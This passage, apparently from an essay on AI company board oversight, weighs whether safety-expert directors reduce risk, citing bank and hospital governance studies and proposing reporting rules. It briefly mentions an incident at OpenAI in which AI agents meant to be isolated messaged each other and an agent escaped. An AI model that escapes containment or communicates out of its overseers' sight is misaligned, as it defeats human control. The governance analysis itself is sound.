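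That account comes from three people who had just lost their jobs. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The committee can find out whether staff are afraid without deciding who is right about the firings. It could survey staff anonymously and compare how many concerns reached directors in the three months before and after the firings. A sharp fall would be a warning, unless the underlying problems had also become rarer.

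### Experts who favoured more risk

Directors who understand a risk may still want to take it. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied American banks around the 2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse once it came.

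The researchers found that powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve their plans did not explain the pattern. The experts seem to have supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. This evidence is correlational, and banks that planned to enter complicated businesses may have recruited directors who understood them.

For AI companies, this is another reason to pay expert directors in cash and to require experience of preventing harm, as the strict test does. A safety researcher's habits and reputation should make her more cautious, although no study of AI boards has tested this.

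In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on the strength of their risk management, both on the board and below it. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was a senior executive with pay closer to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with financial experience. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on their worst days of the year.

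The score combines several things, so we can't tell from it how much the experienced director contributed. Some banks may also have built strong risk departments because they were already cautious. Still, the two banking studies are consistent. Having a financial expert on the board did not by itself restrain a bank, but banks did better when someone senior inside the bank had the standing to say no.

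Whether OpenAI still has an equivalent of that department is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. OpenAI's directors should be able to find out how many people now do this work, who they report to, and whether they can still stop a test.

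### Hospital boards that thought they were doing well

Hospital boards, like those of AI developers, oversee specialists whose mistakes can kill people. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 American nonprofit hospitals for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), and more than 700 replied. Fewer than half ranked quality of care among their board's top two priorities. Boards of hospitals with good records on standard treatments were more likely to have expertise in quality of care and to review data on it regularly.

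The most worrying answers came from the chairs of hospitals with poor records. None thought their hospital was worse than a typical one, and 58% thought it was better. These boards apparently did not know they had a problem to fix, even though hospitals report standard quality measures that anyone can compare. AI developers have few such measures, so their boards could more easily make the same mistake.

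The survey can't establish that attentive boards improved care, because hospitals that are well run in general might also have attentive boards. *Clinicians on the Board* (2013), a study of English hospitals by Gianluca Veronesi, Ian Kirkpatrick and Francesco Vallascas, comes closer to testing whether expertise on a board helps. Hospitals with a higher share of doctors on their boards got better quality ratings, and the researchers' checks suggested that this was not just because doctors joined the boards of successful hospitals. However, doctors on English hospital boards are often executives who also work in the hospital. They can see its care firsthand, while an outside director of an AI company has to ask for access to the company's work.

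### Careful companies and frightened ones

Companies choose their directors, which distorts any comparison between boards with a safety expert and boards without one. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 30% chance. The careful developer appoints a safety expert because its founders care about safety, but she has no effect on the risk. Someone comparing the two companies would wrongly conclude that having an expert cuts the risk by two-thirds.

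Fear can produce the opposite mistake, making a useful director look harmful. Suppose the careless developer has an accident and then appoints an expert, who reduces its risk from 30% to 20%. The careful developer, still at 10%, sees no need for one. The company with the expert then has twice the risk of the other, although she has cut its risk by a third.

Christiano's appointment could mislead in this way, because he joined OpenAI seven weeks after it disclosed the attack. Boeing also recruited safety experts after two crashes, and a panel later blew out of one of its aircraft. In a database that recorded only whether a company had an expert on its board and whether it had a serious incident, both companies would look like evidence against expert directors.

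Comparing a company with its own past introduces another error. Companies tend to appoint experts after an unusually bad year, so an average year afterwards would look like an improvement even if the expert did nothing. OpenAI also changed its sandboxes, its monitoring and its rules on internet access within months of the attack. If it has no similar incident in 2027, Christiano will be only one of many possible reasons.

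A better test would examine how directors reach their decisions. Before discussing a release, each member of a safety committee could privately write down whether they would approve it, delay it or attach conditions, and why. The secretary would keep these notes with the final decision, and an outside researcher could read them two years later. If three of four members first favoured release but all four finally required another month of tests, the researcher could tell from the notes and minutes whose argument changed their minds. Some directors would refuse to take part, because a plaintiff could demand the notes in a lawsuit. But regulators and researchers would learn more from 20 such decisions than from waiting for an accident.

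### What the seat needs beside it

An expert director's value depends heavily on the information she receives. In a simple model, the chance that a warning leads to timely action is the chance that it reaches the board, times the chance that the directors understand it, times the chance that they then act in time. The figures below are invented, and the chance of acting in time is 50% in every row.

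| | Warning arrives | Directors understand it | Board prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| An expert director | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| Better reporting | 80% | 30% | 12% |
| Both | 80% | 90% | 36% |

In the model, the expert adds 6 percentage points on a badly informed board and 24 on a well-informed one. The first figure is a little too low, because a good director would demand better reports. Both figures assume that the board has the power to act.

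A lone expert can be expected to notice gaps in what managers show the board, delay a release while managers fill them, and explain to colleagues why a result is alarming. Kolter's testimony fits that description. A lone expert can't be expected to catch an escaped agent over a weekend or find an incident that nobody logged. She also can't quickly change a company's culture, which Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed for the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

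The most useful addition would be a rule that warnings must reach her without anyone first judging their importance. A duty to report "serious" incidents would not have helped in May, because the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages did not recognise the danger, but a duty to report any contact between agents that were supposed to be isolated probably would have. The committee would get many trivial reports, which is one reason it needs staff to sort them.

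Outside assessors can also supply some of the information. Apollo Research, one of the four groups now assessing OpenAI, will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Directors have a duty of confidentiality, so OpenAI has much less excuse for withholding any deleted passages from them.

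OpenAI and Anthropic therefore need different things next. OpenAI's committee already has two AI safety specialists, and adding a third would probably prevent less harm than giving the committee prompt reports and people to read them. Anthropic's committee has none, so adding one could greatly improve the directors' understanding of the test results that managers already send them.
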